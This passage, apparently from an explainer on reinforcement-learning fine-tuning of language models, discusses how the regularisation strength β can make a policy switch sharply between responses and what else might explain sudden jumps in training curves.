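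The switch between two responses is sharper when the better one starts out rarer. If it starts e^L times less likely than its rival, 1/β must rise by about 4.4/L of its value at the crossover, where the two are equally likely, to take the better response from 10% to 90% of their combined probability. That rise is nearly 100% for full working against the wrong answer, where L is 4.5, 16% for a response that starts a trillion times less likely, and 0.4% when L is 1,000. If the gap in log-probability grows with the length of a response, length corresponds to the number of particles, and very long responses could switch almost abruptly as β changes.

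But most runs hold β fixed, so a jump during training usually needs another explanation. The policy may have sampled a rewarded response for the first time. The jump may also come from how researchers score success. If a task needs ten correct steps and the accuracy of each step climbs smoothly from 80% to 95%, the share of complete solutions rises from 11% to 60%. A third possibility, from Huang and colleagues' theory, is a long plateau while the best response is too rare to affect the gradient, then a rapid rise once that response becomes common again.

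A jump in a single training curve could come from either a transition in the optimum or a delay in reaching it. Researchers could test for a real transition by training to convergence at many closely spaced values of β and checking whether the switch sharpens as responses get longer. GX-Chen and colleagues trained this way in a simulation with 100 options and found the switch near the predicted β, but they didn't test whether it sharpens with response length.
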